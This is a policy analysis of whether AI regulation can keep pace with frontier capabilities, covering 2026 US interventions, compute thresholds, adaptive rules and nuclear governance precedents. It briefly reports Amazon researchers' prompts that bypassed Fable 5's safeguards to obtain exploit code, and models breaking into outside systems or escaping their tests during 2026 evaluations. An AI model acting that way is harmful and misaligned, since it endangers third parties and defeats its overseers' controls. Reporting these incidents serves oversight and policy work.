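These five cases are examples rather than a representative sample, and all of them entered into force. The nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996 still has not, because 44 named states must ratify it first and several have refused. The Montreal Protocol, one of the two quickest cases, built on a general convention to protect the ozone layer that governments had agreed on in 1985. The other, the Mine Ban Treaty, was quick because its supporters went ahead without the United States, Russia and China. That can work for landmines, since each country that gives them up makes its own territory safer. A frontier AI treaty without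 the United States and China would leave out most of the leading developers.

The only binding treaty on AI so far comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Its members began negotiating in 2022 and, as Gstrein and colleagues note, adopted the text on 17 May 2024. Two years is quick, but the convention sets out broad principles on human rights and democracy and leaves each government considerable freedom over how to apply them to private companies. It also needed five ratifications and then a three-month wait before it could bind anyone.

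The talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input, are the slow case closest to AI. The parties to a UN convention on conventional weapons decided in 2013 to discuss the subject. Their experts met informally from 2014 and in a formal group from 2017, under a consensus rule that lets any state block a decision. In November 2026, after 13 years, governments agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat reported that the experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. Slow procedure only partly explains the delay, since the United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules.

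### Counting the doublings

The table compares these durations with the growth in time horizons. If a capability doubles every D months, it doubles T/D times during a process that lasts T months, growing by a factor of 2^(T/D). For the two longest processes, the table uses a doubling time of seven months, METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025. For the others, it uses 3.6 months (109 days), METR's estimate for growth since 2024 on its original tasks.

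| Process | Length in months | Doubling time in months | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average OSHA standard | 93 | 7 | 13.3 | about 10,000-fold |
| EU AI Act, proposal to enforcement | 63 | 7 | 9 | about 500-fold |
| RAISE Act, introduction to effect | 22 | 3.6 | 6.1 | about 70-fold |
| One-year rulemaking | 12 | 3.6 | 3.3 | about 10-fold |
| 30-day review of a model | 1 | 3.6 | 0.28 | about 1.2-fold |

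The figure for the EU is probably too low. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of under four minutes, and in February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours. That is at least a 180-fold increase in 35 months, whereas doubling every seven months would have given only a 32-fold increase. The OSHA row is hypothetical, because nobody knows whether such growth can continue for almost eight years.

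On these numbers, if a regulator takes a year to write a rule about what models can do, the models in use when it finishes will have ten times the time horizon of those in use when it started. A 30-day review avoids this problem almost entirely because the model under test is still close to the frontier when the review ends, but the regulator needs standing powers to carry it out.

The count of doublings is misleading when a rule does not depend on how capable models are. A duty to report serious incidents applies equally to a model with a horizon of one hour and one with a horizon of one month. The same is true of the EU's ban on generating sexual images of people without their consent and the Commission's power to demand access to a model. Delay still leaves people unprotected in these cases, but the rule is no less suitable when it arrives. Doublings matter most for rules based on an assumption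 about what models can do, such as a fixed list of dangerous abilities or a compute threshold meant to pick out the most capable models.

The AI Act's history also fits the count of doublings poorly. ChatGPT came fewer than three doublings after the Commission's proposal, yet it exposed a serious gap, because the proposal assumed that each system would have a definite purpose. A new kind of product had made the first draft out of date, and time horizons don't predict new kinds of product. By the same seven-month measure, more than six doublings followed between ChatGPT and the start of enforcement. The 2026 amendment nevertheless left the Act's core obligations unchanged, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. It is too early to say whether the duties for general-purpose models work, since the Commission has had the power to enforce them only since August.

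## What happened when governments acted within days or weeks?

In 2026 the US government intervened several times in the release of frontier models, once within three days of a launch. In 2023 China wrote general rules for AI services in a few months. The main cases differ in legal force as well as speed.

| Case | Trigger | Legal tool | Time to act | Time to reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order on early access to models, June 2026 | Anthropic's announcement of a model skilled at hacking | Executive order, voluntary for developers | About two months, then two more to agree details | Not reversed |
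| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards | Export-control law | Three days after release | 18 days |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Security concerns | None (a White House request) | Before release | 13 days |
| White House accord, September 2026 | AI agents breaking into outside systems | None (a voluntary pledge) | About two months | Not reversed |
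| China's generative AI measures, 2023 | ChatGPT and its Chinese rivals | Ministerial rules under existing laws | About four months from draft to force | Not reversed |

### The June order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical analysis from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, traces President Trump's order on frontier AI to that announcement.

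Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May with industry chief executives present, but the White House called off the signing at the last minute after technology executives opposed the order and the president and his advisers had doubts. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* compares the final text with a leaked draft and finds one notable change, which cut the government's early access to a model from 90 days to 30. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported fears that voluntary review could turn into licensing. It also objected that personal influence on the president had stopped a very mild measure.

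On 2 June, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that gave officials 60 days to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency, which runs US electronic intelligence, decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

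The order created no standing powers. Officials could see a model early if its developer agreed, but the order gave them no power to block its release. The threshold is also based only on cyber capabilities, so a model dangerous mainly because of its knowledge of biology would not meet it.

### Eighteen days without Fable

Ten days later, the government used a much stronger tool, an export-control directive. Anthropic had released two versions of one underlying model on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners who defend computer systems. At 5:21 that Friday afternoon, Anthropic received the directive, which barred every foreign national from using either version. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban covered foreigners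 inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later identified the trigger as a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model then pointed out several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, every other model it tested, including several older and weaker ones, could write the same code. Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the finding minor, and officials may have had evidence they did not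 share. But Anthropic also reports that testers at the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, agreed that Fable's original safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

The department allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious ways around those safeguards, and computing power for research. A statute might well require the first two from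 every frontier developer, whereas these promises bind only Anthropic.

If keeping pace means being able to act before harm spreads, this is the best result so far, because the order took effect within hours. However, it worked only because Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls or rents. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was one of the models that could reproduce the Amazon finding, and the directive did not affect it. Anthropic's evidence therefore suggests that the same ability remained available elsewhere throughout the 18 days. Meanwhile, customers around the world lost access to a model because of a decision in which their own governments had no part.

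### GPT-5.6

The next intervention came before the model was public and used no legal instrument. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview for about 20 partners on 26 June. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer".

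OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, and he praised the government's technical abilities (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). But in a statement quoted by DW, OpenAI said that "this kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default.

Sources disagree about whether OpenAI had a real choice. The company called its cooperation voluntary, and in Axios's *Scoop* (2026) on the lifting of the restrictions, a White House official said OpenAI had not needed permission to launch. The Center for American Progress argues that the treatment of Anthropic two weeks earlier was an implicit threat to every other developer. The timing is consistent with that argument, but a company that sells to the government and expects to be regulated by it has other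 reasons to cooperate. An informal request is also hard for a company to challenge in court, because there is little to review if no official has made a formal decision.

### A private rulebook and a public pledge

The rules that might have made such cases predictable arrived in August, but only a few companies saw them. On 4 August, three days after the order's deadline, leading developers met officials at the White House and agreed to the voluntary framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the administration does not plan to publish the framework. It reportedly covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose a "national-security risk", but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either term. It appears to exclude open-weight models. Companies are supposed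 to submit models that are nearly ready for launch, which leaves little time to fix any serious problems found in the review.

There is a case for keeping the test questions secret. If officials published them, developers could train their models to do well on them, and foreign intelligence services could learn what the government is looking for. Those reasons don't apply to the criteria for submitting a model, the time officials have to decide, or how a company can contest the result. Critics with different politics objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, said a rulebook that only technology companies can read does not work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Smaller developers feared that customers would prefer models with apparent government approval.

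During the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The government responded on 29 September with a one-page accord, which Trump signed with leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, the owner of xAI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as "deliberately light-touch". Each company promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to check whether those controls work, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports.

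These promises could suit future models better than the June restrictions, because an auditor can examine a company's controls regardless of which model it is building. Their weakness is enforcement. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. The accord says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserved so much trust after the summer's incidents.

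Five days after the signing, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the US securities regulator, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The group includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, and one of its aims is to prevent overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). The report is due around the start of February 2027. If task length keeps doubling at the recent rate, the best models will by then handle tasks about twice as long as when the group began. Four months is a modest delay by government standards, but the report is only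 the first step towards a rule.

### China's four months

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023 and took comments for a month. It issued the final Interim Measures with six other agencies in July, and they took effect on 15 August, 18 weeks after the draft. That was eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release. The EU's first duties on general-purpose models took effect 32 months after the release.

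China could move this fast because it had already done much of the slow work. The measures are ministerial rules, so they needed no vote in the legislature. They rest on laws about cybersecurity, data and personal information passed between 2016 and 2021. The regulator also had a working registry of algorithms, set up under rules from 2022. Providers whose services could influence public opinion had to pass a security assessment and register there.

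The month of comments led the agencies to loosen the draft. It would have required providers to guarantee that their training data was accurate, which no developer of a large language model can do. The final version requires them to take effective steps to improve the data's quality. The agencies also exempted research and any service not offered to the public in China, which removed a large burden from developers still trying to catch up with American ones.

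Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the public at the end of August 2023, after Chinese officials had cleared them. Early in 2024, a national standards committee set more detailed requirements for testing a service, including a bank of at least 2,000 questions and a minimum pass rate of 90%. By the end of that year, 302 generative AI services had registered with the national regulator. Rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. The State Council, China's cabinet, had planned a general AI law in 2023 but left it off its legislative plan for 2025.

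China is the one case in which a government acted quickly and also published rules that lasted. But those rules deal mainly with what chatbots tell the public, including whether they respect "core socialist values". They exempt research, so they don't cover the stage at which American models escaped from their tests in 2026. Registration also works in practice much like a licence, and officials have wide discretion over who gets one even though the criteria are published.

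### Presidential regulation

The American interventions fit what the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call "presidential regulation", in which a president regulates part of the economy directly, bypassing Congress and the usual agency process. The authority comes from broad powers that Congress has delegated or from the president's constitutional role in foreign affairs, national security and emergencies. Presidents of both parties have done this. They can act quickly because the Administrative Procedure Act, which established the notice-and-comment process, does not apply to the president, and because courts defer to presidents on national security.

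Meyer and Sitaraman consider the results less transparent, less accountable and less stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart apply this criticism to the events of June and note that both restrictions ended through informal negotiations. Strictly speaking, the Commerce Department issued the directive to Anthropic, but the distinction matters little here because the 2018 export-control statute exempts such decisions from notice and comment and from most ordinary judicial review.

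The record supports all three complaints. The letter to Anthropic gave no specific reasons, and the August framework remains private. Policy was also unstable. The White House disclaimed any licensing requirement on 2 June, but the Commerce Department imposed one on Anthropic ten days later and dropped it before the end of the month. Accountability is the most serious problem because the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had tried to designate a "supply chain risk". Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell a safety decision from retaliation. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could use the same discretion to hold back one company's model while a favoured competitor released its own.

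Defenders of the June actions can reply that the government had no other way to act in time. Congress had passed no law, and a federal rule would have taken years. California's SB 53 does not let officials block a release, and the European Commission's enforcement powers did not start until August. The critics accept part of this argument. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a statute that sets out a fair and transparent process.

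This is a good defence of using export controls in an emergency, although Anthropic's tests call into question whether there was one. It doesn't justify secrecy well, because officials could have told Anthropic what worried them without waiting for Congress, and by August they had had two months to write publishable criteria. The think tank's alternative would still let officials act quickly. Congress would allow the executive branch to restrict a model temporarily, provided that it disclosed the restriction and courts could review it. Congress might also be able to overrule the restriction. The June directive suggests that officials would use such a power quickly enough.

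They would still need a standard for when to use it. Anthropic has proposed scoring each way around a model's safeguards on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. This would be more predictable than an unexplained letter. But by Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first point, so the company's model would probably have stayed online under this standard. That is a reason for a public authority to write the standard. Until one does, developers have to guess which models the government will hold back next, based on what happened to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

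## Which designs let rules change as fast as the technology?

A published rule would spare developers that guesswork, but a rule precise enough to plan around can be out of date within a year. The usual answer is adaptive regulation, in which lawmakers write into the rule a way to revise it without passing a new law each time. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock recommend definitions that officials can update faster than a statute. They also want governments to acquire staff and authority before anyone knows which rules they will need. Adaptive designs differ in who changes the rule, how long the change takes and what tends to go wrong.

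### Compute thresholds

Training compute is attractive as a legal trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The developer must then assess the model for serious dangers, reduce them and report incidents. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

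The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new legislative vote, through a delegated act, a binding measure adopted under a power in the original law. The AI Act requires it to do so when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms as one possible reason. The Commission must first draft the measure and consult national experts. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period to six months. At the recent rate, time horizons grow by almost 80% in three months. The Commission can act more directly on a single model below the threshold, by designating it if its abilities or reach match those of models above the threshold.

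In California, by contrast, only the legislature can change the definition, though from 2027 the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' similar laws as a de facto national standard. The similarity is convenient for companies, but changing the number in the definition in all three states now requires each legislature to act.

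Until recently, most analysts expected fixed thresholds to become too low. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to raise them over time or cope with a large number of models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. It also tested a relative threshold, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. That threshold would apply to about 15 new models a year and would rise without amendment.

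In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) described a different danger, that thresholds based on training compute miss a newer way of making models more capable. Most frontier rules assumed that more capable models would come from larger runs of pretraining, the first and traditionally most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Caputo pointed to evidence that this approach was reaching its limits. Companies were turning instead to having models reason for longer when they are used.

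Figures from Anthropic suggest that the problem is real but that its cause is partly different. In December 2026 Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations. The online commentator backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total includes reinforcement learning, and a reply there points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still exceed 10²⁶. The state laws also count reinforcement learning, so these models fell below the threshold because Anthropic needed fewer operations than legislators had expected, not because it moved work to a later stage of training that the law ignores.

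The state laws require a transparency report before a developer releases a frontier model, but their definition excludes Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. The Chinese outlet IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Sam McCandlish said a threshold of 10²⁶ alone had also left the Hugging Face breach outside regulation. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes its training is more efficient than theirs.

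David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, opposes the lower threshold. When a draft federal bill containing it circulated in October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quoted his prediction that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models use about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times more, and that small firms would find compliance hardest to afford. Kaplan's disclosure undermines the claim about leading models, at least for Anthropic, but Kumar and Manning's forecast supports the claim about small firms.

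A threshold of 10²⁶ therefore misses some of the best models, while one of 10²⁵ will catch many ordinary ones, and no threshold avoids both errors. A formula that raised the threshold each year would have missed even more of the best models. A threshold set relative to the largest training run has the same weakness, and it also requires regulators to know the size of that run, which companies usually keep secret.

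### Triggers based on capability

A more direct approach is to attach duties to what a model can do. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make that help very hard to obtain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all made such "if-then" commitments. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany objects that these commitments don't bind every developer, carry no penalties and leave each company to decide what counts as sufficient. Skladany proposes writing triggers into statutes, along with sliding scales that tighten the safeguards as models improve.

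Senator Mark Kelly has proposed something close to this. As Kornbluh describes the plan, technical, defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and specify the safeguards for each level. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs already work under a similar system of biosafety levels. The agencies would have six months to publish the standards. A controversial federal rule usually takes two to four years, so Congress would probably have to exempt them from some normal procedures.

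Measurement is the weak point, because tests go out of date quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that most benchmarks saturate, or stop being informative, within years or even months. A statute that named a particular test would soon treat every new model alike. The paper presents a statistical method that places many benchmarks and models on one scale, so regulators could replace a saturated test without starting again. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a regulator that updates its tests every quarter.

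Developers have also suggested using pretraining loss, which doesn't saturate in this way. It measures how badly a model predicts text before the company refines it, and a lower loss generally means a stronger model. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a set milestone. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but warned that loss has drawbacks as a limit. It doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, so a developer could make a model much better at hacking without changing its pretraining loss.

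Testing a model before release also assumes that it won't change afterward. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) considers what would happen if models kept learning from their users, as developers would like them to. A model that passed its audit might later acquire a dangerous skill in a university laboratory, or lose a safeguard through repeated use. Regulators would then need to monitor models continuously, possibly checking each user's copy separately, which would raise privacy problems.

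Legislators can define the harm instead of naming a test. Anthropic's draft bill, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), would let the government block a model that threatens more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The three state laws define catastrophic risk with the same figures. This wording will stay usable as AI changes because it hardly depends on the technology. But officials still need the same imperfect tests to predict whether a model could do such harm.

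### Principles in the statute, detail elsewhere

The EU's AI Act sets broad duties for providers of general-purpose models and leaves the methods to a code of practice. Independent experts led the drafting, with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published the code in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, and one that doesn't must satisfy the Commission in some other way. Most leading Western developers signed, but Meta declined and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

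The Commission's AI Office can encourage a revision of the code without reopening the Act. This is faster than legislation, but the first version still took more than nine months, close to the 12-month median for an American federal rule. Because the code depends on companies signing it, they also have considerable influence over its content. The Act limits this influence by allowing the Commission to impose common rules if no adequate code exists.

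Some American states have gone further and let each large developer write the detail in its own safety framework, which it must then follow. Illinois law requires these developers to review their frameworks every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. A company can update its framework faster than a regulator could usually update its own rules, but it can also weaken the framework just as quickly.

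The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends this arrangement as a way to gather evidence for later laws. The arrangement trusts companies to design their own practices because they hold much of the expertise, provided that public bodies can verify their claims. California can so far do this only in part because, according to the report, it still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

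### Deadlines, defaults and sunsets

An agency may have the power to update a rule and not use it. In 1984, Congress had little confidence that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was willing to regulate hazardous waste, so it amended the law to require the EPA to set treatment standards for one group of wastes after another. The amendment included what lawyers call a "hammer", which banned land disposal of any of these wastes for which the EPA had not set a standard by 8 May 1990.

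The EPA left many wastes in the earlier groups without standards, and a milder default applied to them in the meantime, but it completed the last group on the final day. Companies normally gain when an agency is late. Under the hammer, however, missing the final deadline meant a ban, so companies that produced waste had good reason to want a workable standard on time.

Kornbluh wants Congress to use the same device for AI, with specific duties, firm deadlines and default rules that apply automatically. One reason is that the Supreme Court now lets the president fire the heads of most independent agencies at will. A default written by Congress would take effect even if the president didn't want the agency to act.

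A good default is harder to choose for AI than for waste. In 1984 engineers already knew how to treat many of the wastes, and a ban on untreated disposal was easy to understand. A ban on releasing powerful models until an agency had published its standards would also block harmless ones, and officials in a hurry might publish weak standards just to lift the ban. A mild default, such as accepting each company's own framework, would bring back the incentive to delay. Legislatures can also remove a default before it applies, much as the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems.

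A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Congress attached sunsets to several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001. It renewed them repeatedly, then let three lapse in March 2020 because it could not agree on terms. A sunset forces a decision, but that decision returns to the legislature, the slowest institution in the process, and if the legislature is deadlocked, the protection ends.

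### Licensed private auditors

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets" to avoid relying on slow agencies. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum acceptable level of some risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI developer would have to hire one of these regulators and follow its rules. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and could change them without a public rulemaking. The government would check the results and withdraw licences from regulators that failed.

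Regulators could also compete by being lenient, because developers choose which one to pay. Hadfield and Clark rely on government oversight to prevent this, but the government would need to measure outcomes well. That is very difficult for rare catastrophes, because a careless regulator and a careful one may both go years without one.

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, drew on this idea. In its original form, the state's attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models, and a certified developer would have had some protection in lawsuits over injuries. Critics can fairly say that such a trade gives up one of the few checks that work without a regulator in return for a certificate from a body the developer picked.

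Illinois has chosen a narrower version. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state to require annual outside audits of large frontier developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the conditions. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must let the auditor see unredacted documents but may forbid copying or note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

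These auditors check whether a company has substantially complied with the Act, including its own framework. They don't write any rules, so a developer with a poor framework could still get a good audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026, but the first audits are not due until 2028, about five doublings later at the recent rate. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors, because financial auditors lack knowledge of AI safety and AI researchers often lack audit experience or independence. Companies with revenue above $500 million face a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation.

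Two proposals from late 2026 would address some of these weaknesses. According to Kornbluh, an expert report commissioned by Governor Newsom proposes that state-licensed auditors continuously oversee the largest developers. A bill by Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs would have the government assign the testers, so that developers could no longer pick a lenient one.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

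If no number reliably identifies dangerous models, the law can instead impose duties on the companies that build them. Like the audits promised in the September accord, these duties do not depend on which model a company is training, and they can cover systems it uses internally and never releases.

The state laws do this only in part. Their heaviest duties apply only to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have worked on a model above 10²⁶ operations, so a rich company whose training runs all stay below that figure avoids them. Revenue is also a doubtful measure, since a well-funded laboratory may have no product to sell. SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, instead covers developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model above 10²⁵ operations (Lifland, Halstead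 and colleagues, *Analyzing SB 27*, 2026). The spending test makes the low compute threshold much less of a burden on small firms.

The drawback is that a small company with a very capable model escapes regulation. This risk grows as better algorithms reduce the money needed to reach a given level of ability. Wilf-Townsend sees a further limit if models learn continually. Developers are a sensible target today because they understand and control their models. If an insurance agent's daily use gradually taught a model to discriminate, the agent would have changed the model while knowing little about how it worked, and the developer, which understood the model, would have lost some control over it.

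### Do officials actually revise adaptive rules?

The frontier AI laws are too new to have a record of scheduled revision. Older American rules have one, and it is mixed.

| Rule | Way of changing it | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone limit in outdoor air | EPA review every five years, from 1980 | New limits in 1997, 2008 and 2015 |
| Lead limit in outdoor air | EPA review every five years, from 1980 | No change from 1978 until 2008 |
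| Size of merger that companies must report | Act of Congress until 2000, then a yearly formula | $15 million from 1976 to 2000; a new figure every year since 2005 |
| Speed of computers that companies may export without a licence | Decision by the president, after notice to Congress | 27-fold increase between 1996 and 2002 |

The EPA can complete a review and keep the old limit, but the lead limit stayed the same largely through neglect. The agency acted only after a court ordered it to finish the review. A duty to review seems to achieve little unless somebody can enforce it. The merger formula has worked far better because it needs no judgement. Each year the Federal Trade Commission adjusts the figure in line with the size of the economy, which official statistics already measure. Frontier AI has no equally accepted index, although the common scale that Ho and colleagues built is a candidate.

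The computer limit is the closest parallel to a compute threshold. For civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, presidents raised it from 7,000 to 190,000 million operations per second in six years. Yet the US Government Accountability Office had concluded by 2000 that the system was ineffective, partly because buyers could link many permitted machines into a more powerful one. The government adopted a new measure only in 2006. Until then, officials had promptly updated a number that was becoming a worse guide to the computing power buyers could assemble. The same could happen if the Commission amended its 10²⁵ threshold every year.

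### Flexibility and legal certainty

Companies need to know what the law will require, and regulators need to be able to change it. Skladany argues that well-designed triggers serve both needs, because a developer can see in advance which duties will follow from which event. This is true as long as both sides can tell when the event has happened. A developer can calculate its training compute to within a reasonable margin, but it is much harder to tell whether a model gives "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, or whether AI has doubled the pace of research, as METR's work at Anthropic showed. The most predictable triggers therefore tend to be the least informative about danger.

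EU legislators faced this choice in 2026. The Commission had proposed that the high-risk duties should begin a set number of months after it confirmed that technical standards were available, or on fixed final dates at the latest. The Parliament and the Council removed the trigger and kept the fixed dates. Companies can now plan, but the duties will apply on those dates even if the standards are late again.

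A notice period is the usual compromise. Officials may change a test or a list of dangerous capabilities, but the change binds developers only after, say, 90 days. That is too long for an urgent danger, so the regulator would also need a temporary emergency power like the one the Center for American Progress proposes. Even then, frequent changes cost money, which is hardest on firms without large legal departments. A handful of developers with billions in revenue can cope with a rule that changes every quarter. If the same rule covers three hundred models, many of them from start-ups, Sacks's objection becomes hard to answer. Legislators who want rules that change quickly therefore have a reason to apply them to few companies.

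## How quickly did nuclear governance develop, and what made it work?

Even rules that can change quickly need governments to agree on them first. Governments have been negotiating over nuclear technology since 1945, so we can compare the steps they took quickly with those that took years.

| Step | Starting point | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First US plan for international control | Committee set up, January 1946 | Report, March 1946 (never adopted) | 10 weeks |
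| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Eisenhower's proposal, December 1953 | Statute in force, July 1957 | 3 years 7 months |
| First IAEA inspection | Statute in force, July 1957 | Research reactor in Norway, 1962 | about 5 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | First US draft, August 1965 | In force, March 1970 | 4 years 7 months |
| Model inspection agreement under the treaty | Committee's first meeting, June 1970 | Text finished, March 1971 | 9 months |
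| Inspection agreements with West Germany and Japan | Treaty in force, March 1970 | In force, February and December 1977 | 7 to 8 years |
| Additional Protocol | Discovery of Iraq's secret programme, mid-1991 | Board approval, May 1997 | about 6 years |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | Three Mile Island accident, March 1979 | Institute founded, December 1979 | 9 months |
| Early Notification Convention | Chernobyl accident, April 1986 | Text adopted, September 1986 | 5 months |

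### The plan of 1946

In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, the US Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson to work out how the world could control atomic energy. A board of consultants led by David Lilienthal and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer did most of the work. The Department of State's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) was ready on 16 March and described itself as "a place to begin".

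The Acheson-Lilienthal report concluded that inspectors could not safely police nuclear industries run by national governments. It recommended that an international authority own or operate every activity that could produce bomb material, and license the rest. According to an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, this was partly because the authors thought a body that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new threats.

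Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946, adding penalties for violators that no great power could veto. Within a week, the Soviet Union replied with the opposite sequence, in which states would ban and destroy all nuclear weapons before discussing controls. In *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, David Fischer doubts that Stalin would have accepted any such transfer of power, since he had already ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. Fischer was a senior official of the agency, so his history is well informed but sympathetic to it.

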